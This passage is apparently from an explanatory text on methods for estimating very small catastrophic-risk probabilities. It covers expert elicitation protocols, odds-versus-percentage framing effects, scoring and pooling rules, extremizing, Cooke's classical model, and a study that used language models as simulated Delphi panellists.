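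Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to the LHC. They supposed, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of catastrophe if the argument were flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument. Their standard seems too demanding, since many possible flaws, such as a misplaced factor of ten in a cosmic-ray count, would not change the conclusion. But they are right that the safety report did not address this probability, and that estimating it takes more than theoretical physics.

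Ord and colleagues respond to some people's fear that the correction would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is harmless. They argue that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the correction is itself mistaken and the report's one in a billion should stand. If the corrected figure would have been one in a million, the remaining 10% chance still raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

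Independent arguments can improve such an estimate, but more guesswork cannot. Like a reactor's backup generators, the arguments help less if one cause can disable them all. The LHC's three layers share some physics, so a single mistake could weaken more than one of them. Having other people redo the calculation also helps. Waiting does not help. RHIC ran for about 25 years without destroying anything, but the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 11% a year from that record, and observer selection weakens even that bound.

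In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the larger a possible harm is, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously. He applies this to AI, where he thinks those who dismiss the danger should first consider how likely they are to be wrong. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights. A one in ten million chance of killing all eight billion people alive still amounts to 800 expected deaths, and this limit is far looser than Kent's standard of one in 10¹⁵ per year. After an assessor has worked out a bound, someone still has to choose between standards like these.

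### Comparing the methods

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates of risks to civilisation or humanity, covering 13 kinds of hazard. They rated each estimation method from very low to high on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use for a small research group, and usefulness of results.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
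| Arguments from humanity's place in history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting detailed scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaging a survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

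The first row includes the "doomsday argument", which is based on the idea that we are unlikely to be living very near the beginning of human history. People have used it to produce estimates ranging from a chance below 2.5% that humanity ends within the next 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it ends this century. Bayesian networks resemble fault trees but let the analyst specify how the parts depend on one another, so they handle shared causes of failure better.

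Laplace's rule and the rule of three belong with the simple models in the second row. Beard and colleagues consider these methods dangerous because they are most persuasive when their users are overconfident about how objective the history is. They still think the methods are useful as a starting point that later evidence can revise. When evidence is scarce, the starting point has an unusually large influence on the answer. Almost half of the sources they reviewed, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to data or a model.

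The ratings are the reviewers' informal judgments, and no one has checked them against outcomes. In these ratings, methods that are easier to use tend to give worse results, a pattern that Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute emphasised in a reply. In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (Baum, 2020), he warned against quick calculations whose flaws are easy to overlook. He added that decision-makers often care less about the final number than about what they can learn from the analysis behind it. In the lunar calculation for RHIC, for example, the table of rival bounds is more informative than any single bound.

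Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that rigour usually takes effort. But they thought researchers could easily be more rigorous with less effort, because so many had used even the simple methods badly. In their original review, they had found that people still cited weak estimates when sounder ones existed, and that few of those who published personal estimates reported any training in calibration.

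## Asking people for very small probabilities

When assessors cannot get a probability from a model or the historical record, they have to ask people for one. Expert elicitation is a structured way to do this. Its details matter more for catastrophes than for most subjects, because changing how assessors ask can shift estimates of very small probabilities by a factor of thousands.

### How an elicitation runs

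Suppose a health ministry wants to know the chance that a virus from a laboratory will kill more than a million people before 2036. The organisers of its panel first define an event that somebody could check, fixing the death toll, the date and who will rule on where the virus came from. If they asked only about "a serious laboratory outbreak", panellists would picture different things. They also ask for a number, because people interpret words about probability very differently. According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, a chapter on forecasting tournaments, the middle half of people's interpretations of "possible" spanned as much as 43 percentage points.

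The panellists then all receive the same evidence, such as the record of past laboratory escapes. Otherwise their estimates may differ only because they have read different things.

Panellists next answer practice questions with known answers, to learn how often the truth falls outside the ranges they give. Practice on ordinary questions may not prepare them to judge a probability as small as 0.01%. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) therefore proposed exercises in simulated worlds where people would judge probabilities below 1%. They concede that a century of research has shown how hard it is to transfer training from one subject to another.

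The panellists now write down their estimates alone, so that the first speaker's number doesn't anchor everyone else's. Each gives a lowest and a highest plausible value as well as a best guess. They then discuss their reasons, mainly to find out whether someone knows a fact the others don't or has read the question differently. Afterward each panellist revises in private, so that a junior virologist can go on disagreeing with a famous one. Karger and colleagues have found that even teams of superforecasters struggle to use the standard checks on conformity, such as appointing a devil's advocate, so it is safer to build independence into the procedure than to ask people for it.

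### Delphi, Sheffield and IDEA

Three well-known protocols arrange these steps differently. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, panellists never meet. They send estimates and written reasons to a facilitator, who circulates an anonymous summary, and they revise their estimates over several rounds.

The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield method, in which panellists write down private judgments and then meet. A facilitator helps them agree on a single probability distribution that an impartial observer might hold after listening to the discussion. Panellists in the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) also hold a discussion, but they don't have to agree. They give second private estimates, which the organisers average.

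| Problem | Delphi | Sheffield | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Panellists see reasons for higher and lower values, but the basic method doesn't require ranges | Panellists set the outer limits of the range before its middle | Panellists give the lowest and highest plausible values before a best guess |
| Anchoring | First answers are private, but the group's summary can become an anchor | First answers are private, and the limits come before any central figure | First answers are private, but panellists see one another's before revising |
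| Dominant voices | Panellists are anonymous to one another | The facilitator has to restrain them, because the group must agree | They can speak in the discussion but cannot set anyone's final answer |

IDEA's arrangement has an advantage for very small probabilities because a single panellist may know of a route to disaster that the others have never considered. A group that must agree may argue that person out of their view, and people who see only a written summary may miss the point of the argument. None of the protocols can correct an error that the whole panel shares.

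Revised estimates usually move closer together, which can mean that people learned something or that they deferred to the group. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) reanalysed a study in which experts estimated the risk of AI-assisted ransomware. A measure of disagreement within the panel fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds, although the experts seldom mentioned the panel's average in their written reasons. Organisers should therefore publish the first estimates alongside the final ones.

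The time and number of experts required also limit what an assessor can do. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants drew on several hundred experts, who estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

### Percentages, odds and lightning

People like round numbers, and the smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 5,000 (0.02%) but wants to give a whole percentage must choose between zero and 1%, which is 50 times too high. If an assessor adds up ten such answers of 1%, the total is 10% instead of 0.2%.

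Answers of exactly zero are also hard to interpret. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 5 of 157 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly zero, and 10 of 161 did so for extinction from nuclear causes. By Bayes' rule, no evidence could change the mind of someone who really believed this. Most of these people probably meant "too small to bother with", which could be one in 10,000 or one in a billion.

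The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public alongside the tournament. Bridget Williams and the institute describe the respondents as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, the median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

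Neither figure deserves much trust. One in 15 million by 2100 is roughly one in 1.2 billion per year. That is about the risk of extinction from an asteroid alone, so it leaves almost no risk from nuclear war, engineered viruses or AI. The 5% figure may mean little more than "small" on a scale from 0 to 100.

The institute changed both the scale and the examples at once, so the result can't show which mattered more. One reader of the institute's post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* thought that a list of very rare events would be the stronger anchor. Another expected the effect to persist with few examples, because people mostly see odds used for remote chances, such as lottery wins, and percentages used for events with probabilities between 5% and 95%. An assessor could separate the two effects by testing each scale with and without the examples.

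The result also weakens David Mandel's comparison between college graduates and specialists, whose estimates of the probability of extinction from AI seemed close, at 2% and 3%. The graduates' figure comes from the percentage version of the survey, so the scale may explain much of the similarity.

Specialists may be less suggestible than the public because they have already thought about the subject, but the survey did not test them. Even if the odds format lowered the AI specialists' 3% estimate by a factor a thousand times smaller than it did the public's, the result would be one in 25,000. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% at least shows that they were willing to give estimates below 1%.

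To check whether a panellist has a stable belief, assessors can ask for the order of magnitude first (between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, say), show the answer as both a percentage and odds, and let the panellist revise it. They can also ask for comparisons with events on both sides of the plausible range, so that the examples don't all push the estimate in the same direction. Karger and colleagues suggest reversing the question, so that the assessor names a probability and the panellist gives the death toll that has that chance of being exceeded. For example, a panellist might say that there is a one in 1,000 chance of a pandemic that kills more than 50 million people. The assessor's choice of probabilities can still influence the answers, but panellists don't have to come up with a very small number themselves.

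### Scores for tiny probabilities

The choice of scoring rule also matters, because the Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are about 0.98 and 1.00, although the second probability is a hundred times smaller. A logarithmic rule scores each forecaster by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, which is about −4.6 for the first and −9.2 for the second. A forecaster who gave the event zero probability scores minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset. Karger and colleagues prefer the logarithmic rule for existential risks.

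A logarithmic score is useful on practice questions and on smaller rare events that sometimes happen. It doesn't help score forecasts of the catastrophe itself, since the two forecasters would still score almost the same if nothing happened.

Some scholars want a rule that punishes underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because underestimates could do far more harm. Karger and colleagues reject this and would instead ask for honest probabilities, leaving policymakers to allow for the greater harm afterward. They argue that if policymakers ignore anything below 1%, researchers should educate them rather than inflate the forecasts. This seems right, since a reader who doesn't know how much an estimate has been inflated can't compare it with any other.

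### When the parts add up to more than the whole

A panellist might give 1% to a pandemic caused by people, then 0.6% to one from a weapons programme, 0.5% to one from terrorists and 0.7% to one from a laboratory accident. If these three categories don't overlap, the first figure should be at least 1.8%.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this pattern in 1994 with support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. A description brings evidence to mind, and the strength of that evidence is its support, s. The judged probability of A rather than B is

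P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

"A pandemic caused by people" may bring to mind one vague scenario, while "a technician catches a modified virus and takes the train home" brings to mind another, with its own support. Splitting a description into parts therefore tends to raise the total probability people assign, even though the parts add no new possibilities. The fault-tree experiment with cars showed the same tendency.

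People's estimates for the parts of a risk can add up to more than their estimate for the whole, and rounding makes this worse when the probabilities are near zero. If a risk has three parts and no estimate can be below 1%, the total is at least 3%. The same problem arises when a risk is divided by time or place. For example, people may judge a war somewhere in the world less likely than their estimates for the separate regions imply.

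Assessors can show panellists the sum of their estimates for the parts and ask them to reconcile it with their estimate for the whole, but panellists can't tell from the arithmetic which figure to change. The estimates for the parts may be too high because each part is vivid, or the estimate for the whole may be too low because people forgot some of what it contains. In the car experiment, forgetting caused much of the problem. It is sensible to ask half the panel about the whole and half about the parts, and to publish both answers.

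### 272 experts and 24 risks

A recent Delphi study shows how much definitions and formats can matter. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk, including fraud, misinformation and cyberattacks. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts gave estimates and reasons, saw everyone's anonymous answers and revised their own. Their average probability of catastrophic harm within five years, assuming organisations and governments took no new measures, was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design.

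"Catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. These thresholds are very different. A hundred billion dollars is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output, and Hurricane Katrina alone did more damage than that. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 from such tournaments. Much of the gap could come from the different definitions.

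Two experts could both give 15%, one thinking of financial losses and the other of deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some of the risks already caused more damage than that each year. The category below ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit neither category.

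The answer format may also have raised the estimates. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Someone who had no idea of the answer and spread the points evenly would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the highest average in the study. People tend to spread their estimates too evenly across the categories they are shown. The study wasn't designed to measure this effect, but a simple experiment could split the top level in two for half the experts and test whether the two new levels together get a larger share than the original one.

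The risks also overlap. If an AI system helped someone build a biological weapon, the event could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10% and six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 89%. If they all described the same few events, it could be as low as the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the joint probability, and they warn readers against inferring a high one. Support theory suggests that experts who had to judge all AI catastrophes together would have given a lower probability than the 24 separate answers imply.

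Some of the categories are causes rather than events. The panel gave a 16.6% chance of catastrophe from "competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. If an unsafe system did $200 billion of damage in 2029, people could argue for years about whether the race had caused it.

The sample probably leaned toward concern about AI risk. The organisers invited 826 experts through channels they could track, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others nominated themselves. All had worked in a relevant role for at least two years or published at least three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. They rated only the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. Saeri and colleagues note that they chose respondents for their knowledge of the risks rather than their forecasting record, and that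 such people may be more worried than AI experts in general. A specialist panel is a reasonable choice for distinguishing between 24 technical risks, but less suitable for estimating the probability of each.

The experts also estimated what would happen if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The estimates fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for competitive dynamics. The researchers kept the description short to avoid anchoring the experts, and they acknowledge that the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

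The study is most useful for sorting risks roughly, but the five risks with the highest expected severity scored too close together to rank, between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. The count of 18 is also uncertain. False information was included at 12.8%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 8.9% to 18.1%.

### Reciprocal scoring

Many of these estimates can't be checked against a clear outcome, so forecasters can't be rewarded for careful answers that way. Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring as a substitute. An organiser randomly divides skilled forecasters into two teams, asks both for the chance of an event such as an engineered pandemic within 25 years, and rewards the members of each team for predicting the other team's median. The forecasters learn their results within days.

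The method depends on what each forecaster expects of the other team. If its members are careful, well informed and trying to find the truth, the best prediction of their answer is the forecaster's own best estimate. But everyone would also get a perfect score if they all answered 1% without thinking. Organisers therefore have to keep the teams from colluding and choose people who will take the work seriously.

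The evidence for reciprocal scoring so far comes from questions whose answers are known, and none of it covers long-run catastrophes. Karger and colleagues, who advocate the method, report that forecasters' reciprocal scores correlate highly with their ordinary accuracy scores in the short run. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post in the newsletter *Telling the Future*, describes predictions of the crowd's forecast as almost as good a way to evaluate forecasters as actual outcomes. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include measures of this kind among their methods for finding skilled forecasters when questions won't resolve for years.

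Reciprocal scoring rewards conformity. Suppose a virologist finds a flaw in a common safety procedure and raises her estimate from 1% to 5%. She knows that the other team hasn't heard of the flaw and will probably say 1%. Her best answer under reciprocal scoring is therefore 1%, which gives her an incentive to leave out the expert knowledge she was invited to contribute. The method also can't detect an error that both teams share.

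Sharing all the evidence with both teams before they answer reduces the problem. So does asking each person for two numbers, their own estimate and their prediction of the other team's. Karger and colleagues recommend asking for both when a question will take years to resolve. The virologist could then report 5% and 1%, and the organiser could ask her why they differ. The organiser can reward only the prediction immediately, so her own estimate still depends on her honesty and effort.

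### A question about other panellists

Confusing these two numbers caused trouble for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 to collect repeated forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's report on the project, covers the first three rounds. In one question, participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match for what had happened when the end of 2030 came.

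The institute first reported the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the share of a panel that will choose a scenario is different from the chance that the scenario will come true. For example, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

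Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. She should therefore expect a share of 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15%, or 21.5%, about twice her probability. The expected share can also understate the probability. Someone who gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and expects 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't, should answer 27%.

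The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scored this question by squared error, so the best answer was a panellist's average expectation. Under absolute error, the first panellist should answer 15%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Few people would work this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question.

The institute corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The report now describes the average expert as expecting 23% of panellists to say that the rapid scenario fits best. The institute's researchers defended the question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. This is a good reason to ask about the votes, but the institute could also have asked the experts directly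 how likely the scenario was. It could then have scored their forecasts of the votes and reported their direct answers as what they believed.

Critics also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher, which left no lower option for participants who expected less progress. Since the question asked for the best match, participants who chose "slow" did not necessarily expect everything in that scenario. The institute agreed to make this clearer. The error affected one of the 18 questions, and the report's main findings also rest on others, but it shows that even forecasting specialists can lose track of what they asked.

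### Language models in place of experts

Running a panel twice with different wording would catch many of these mistakes, but few organisers can afford it. Lorenz and Fritz tested a cheaper option, using language models for every role in a Delphi study. They prompted one model to answer as five experts, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. A model acting as mediator summarised the answers anonymously, and the simulated experts then revised their answers.

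Lorenz and Fritz began with quantities they could check. The panels had to estimate how often an AI system succeeded on a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other systems. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true success rates and an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. When the names of the systems and tasks were hidden, the correlation turned negative on two of the three sets of tasks, so the panels were using knowledge of the systems and not only patterns in the numbers. The panels' ranges were much less reliable than their estimates, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

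The researchers then repeated three studies of human experts, with AI models in place of the experts. In one, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with help from AI systems of different abilities. The panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by only 5 points, and Claude's by 12.8. The models matched the experts less closely in a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. For 2050, under strong warming, their medians were about 65 mm, against 120 mm for the human experts. Agreement with people is weak evidence of accuracy, since both may be wrong.

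The method was most useful for finding a badly worded question. In the ransomware study, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was meant to ask for the size of a payment when a victim pays, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures, getting $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the misunderstanding in the models' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's answers then came within 6% of the human median. An organiser could run the same check at little cost before sending a questionnaire to people.

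Personas running on the same model give similar estimates, so five simulated experts don't provide five independent opinions. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and by only 0.5 points after seeing the mediator's summary. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterward. To measure uncertainty, an assessor should use several models and look at their first-round estimates, because the close agreement at the end comes largely from the procedure.

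These comparisons also don't test very small probabilities. In the malware study, most estimates were between about 27% and 82%. Someone who wants a language model to estimate a one in 10,000 risk should first repeat the lightning experiment on that model, asking the same question in percentages and in odds.

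## Combining the estimates

Suppose five panellists put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The mean is 7.2%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean of their odds is about 0.74%. The highest result is almost ten times the lowest. The choice of formula can therefore matter as much as the choice of panel, since AI specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of about eight in the 2022 tournament.

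The formula matters much less for moderate probabilities. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) uses the example of a meteorologist whose hurricane models give probabilities of 10%, 25% and 70%. Their mean is 35%, the geometric mean of their odds gives 31%, and the median is 25%. Most tests of these formulas used forecasts in this middle range, so they provide little evidence about which formula is best for very small probabilities.

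### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

The odds of an event are p ÷ (1 − p), so a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. To find the geometric mean of five panellists' odds, an assessor multiplies them together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. Raising one panellist's answer from 0.01% to 0.1% increases the mean odds by about the same factor as raising it from 1% to 10%. The table shows how each kind of average changes when one panellist changes an answer.

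| Change to the panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 1% | 0.74% |
| 30% becomes 60% | 13.2% | 1% | 0.95% |
| 0.01% becomes 0.0001% | 7.2% | 1% | 0.30% |
| 0.01% becomes zero | 7.2% | 1% | 0% |

The most worried panellist's estimate of 30% contributes 6 of the mean's 7.2 percentage points. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that averaging is correct when one of several alternatives is true and each estimate is right for one of them. That would be the case if the five panellists had rival theories of the hazard, exactly one of which was right, and each theory was equally likely to be the right one. The mean is misleading if the most worried panellist misread the question.

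According to Tammet and colleagues, the geometric mean is exact when everyone reports the same evidence and their answers differ only by noise that cancels out on the odds scale. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it because it takes experts' low probabilities seriously, and notes that it has typically beaten the arithmetic mean on real data. But people's answers near zero can shift by a factor of thousands when an assessor changes the scale. A panellist who hesitates between one in 10,000 and one in a million may choose almost arbitrarily, yet choosing the lower figure more than halves the group's answer. A single zero makes the group's answer zero, and several participants in the 2022 tournament gave zero for extinction.

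The median is not distorted by typing errors or careless zeros, and it was more accurate than individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. But it also gives no extra weight to an extreme answer that has good reasons behind it. If the panellist who said 30% is the only one who knows about a serious flaw in a laboratory's air filters, the median stays at 1%.

Adding the medians for separate routes to disaster can also give the wrong total. Suppose three specialists each see a 3% chance of disaster by a different route and almost no chance by the other two. The median for every route is close to zero, so the sum of the medians is negligible, although all three specialists put the overall risk at about 3%. The means are about 1% for each route and add up to the overall 3%. An assessor who uses medians should take the median of the panellists' totals instead of adding up the medians for each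 route.

### Extremizing

A combined estimate should sometimes be more extreme than every individual estimate in the group, but an average never can be. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each then sees a different, independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone who saw both pieces would multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or 94%, whereas any average of the two estimates is 80%.

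Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the pooled estimate away from 50%. The usual method is to average the logarithms of the odds and multiply the result by a factor greater than one. A factor of two turns 80% into 94%. The Good Judgment Project's winning algorithm used extremizing. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives a mathematical reason for its success. When forecasters differ in how much they know, a small push is more likely to improve their average than to harm it.

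Raising the combined estimate to 94% is a mistake if both people had read the same report. Their shared evidence supports 80%, and the higher figure counts the report twice. This is a serious worry for panels on AI or engineered viruses, whose members often know the same few papers and one another's arguments.

Extremizing can be even more misleading for rare events. Suppose the historical record suggests a 0.1% chance of an outbreak. Two virologists each find a separate warning sign, and each raises the estimate to 1%. Each sign multiplies the odds by about ten, so both together multiply the odds by about 100, which raises the chance to about 9%. The mean, median and geometric mean of the two estimates are all 1%. Extremizing away from 50% with a factor of two gives 0.01%, which is about 900 times too low. It is also below the original 0.1%, even though both virologists found evidence of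 a higher risk.

*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) argues that forecasters should push an average forecast away from the base rate rather than away from 50%. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, this method would raise the forecast, because the forecasters evidently know something that makes rain more likely than usual. Pushing away from 50% would mistakenly lower it.

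A factor of 1.5 lowers the five panellists' combined estimate from 0.74% to 0.06% if the neutral point is 50%, but raises it to 2% if the neutral point is a base rate of 0.1%. Nobody knows the base rate of a catastrophe that has never happened, and reasonable ways of counting past years give answers that differ by thousands of times. Assessors should not adjust such estimates unless they can show that the panellists had separate evidence and that the base rate is sound.

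### Cooke's classical model

These formulas treat all panellists equally, although some may be much better than others at judging uncertainty. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to test them and weight their answers by the results. Its users call it the classical model. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe the procedure:

1. The analyst writes about ten seed questions from the specialists' own field. The analyst knows the true values or will learn them during the study, but the specialists do not know them. Unpublished data and forthcoming reports are good sources. Almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, do not work, because specialists answer them no better than anyone else and their scores do not predict how well they judge their own subject.
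2. For each seed question and each question of real interest, every specialist gives three values. The specialist thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest.
3. The analyst gives each specialist a calibration score, based on how often the true values fell where the specialist said they would, and an information score, based on how narrow the ranges were.
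4. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each specialist's weight, then takes a weighted average of the specialists' probability distributions.

The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for the gap between these expected shares, p, and the actual shares, s, over N questions:

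T = 2N × Σ s ln(s ÷ p)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated specialist would get a gap of at least T by chance, assuming the seed questions are independent. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The information score is Σ p ln(p ÷ r), where r is the share of the whole plausible range that each interval covers. A specialist who spreads the probability evenly over that range scores zero.

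Suppose two specialists, one confident and one cautious, answer ten seed questions. For each question, both give the centre of the plausible range as their middle value. The confident specialist's 90% range covers a fifth of the plausible range, while the cautious specialist's covers half.

| | Confident specialist | Cautious specialist |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each interval (expected: 0.5, 4.5, 4.5, 0.5) | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0, 5, 4, 1 |
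| Gap T | 10.6 | 1.5 |
| Calibration score | 0.014 | 0.68 |
| Information score | 1.15 | 0.37 |
| Product | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| Weight | 6% | 94% |

Half the true values fell outside the confident specialist's ranges, when only one in ten should have. The specialist's information score is about three times higher because the ranges are narrower, but this doesn't make up for a calibration score about 50 times lower. Colson and Cooke report the same pattern in real panels, where information scores differ by a factor of about three and calibration scores by several orders of magnitude.

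Suppose the two specialists judge whether a flood will rise above a city's sea wall. The confident one says 1% and the cautious one says 10%. Equal weights give 5.5%, while performance weights give about 9.5%. In practice, analysts also drop everyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off. They choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score. A cut-off of 0.05 would leave only the cautious specialist.

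The calibration score measures something different from the Brier score. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, compares two imaginary weather forecasters who use each probability from 5% to 95% equally often. For the first, it rains exactly as often as the forecasts imply. For the second, it never rains after a forecast below 50% and always rains after one above 50%. The second gets the better score on a rule closely related to Brier's, but Cooke's method ranks the first higher. The second is more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Cooke's ranking makes more sense when a regulator has to compare the probability itself with a safety limit.

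### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Specialists differ enough in calibration to make testing them worthwhile. Colson and Cooke analysed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 and found that only 87 of the 320 specialists had a calibration score above 0.05, while about a third scored below 0.0001. Peer ratings are no substitute for testing, because they reflect seniority and publications and correspond poorly to scores on seed questions.

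In an older set of 45 studies, performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the researchers compared them using the same seed questions and scoring formula that they had used to set the performance weights. This favors performance weights, so the result is weak evidence that they would do better on new questions.

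Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, had raised this objection in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), asking how the method performs out of sample, on questions not used to set the weights. He took 14 of the studies, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights won in nine studies, but chance alone would produce at least that many wins about a fifth of the time.

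Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against his method, because it gives more weight to the specialists who got that question badly wrong and then uses those weights to predict its answer. He instead used half of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the other half to test them, then swapped the halves. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. The reply is convincing about the bias, but the comparisons came from only 13 studies that had unusually many seed questions.

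*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports the largest of these tests on newer studies. Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, for every possible split.

| Performance weights compared with equal weights | Same questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in which performance weights scored higher | 32 of 33 | 26 of 33 |
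| Typical ratio of combined scores | 3.4 | 1.4 |

If the two methods were equally good, 26 or more wins would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. Clemen was right that testing on the same questions had exaggerated the benefit, but some benefit remains, and it comes from narrower ranges. On new questions the performance-weighted panels were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but less well calibrated. For assessing catastrophes, the narrower ranges don't make up for the worse calibration, because it matters most that the ranges include the extreme outcomes.

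Cooke invented the method, and the comparison uses his scoring formula. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues used a simpler measure on an earlier set of studies and found that the performance-weighted panel's middle value was closer to the truth in 74% of out-of-sample predictions. This suggests the advantage does not depend entirely on his formula.

Ten seed questions are still very few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. The method can probably identify very overconfident specialists, but not rank the good ones.

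Errors on different seed questions may also share a cause. If eight of ten questions are about economic growth in different countries, one unexpected recession can make a well-calibrated economist look poorly calibrated. Calleo examined three social-science studies and estimated that their 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In his simulations, the standard test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%.

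### What specialists expect from the ice sheets

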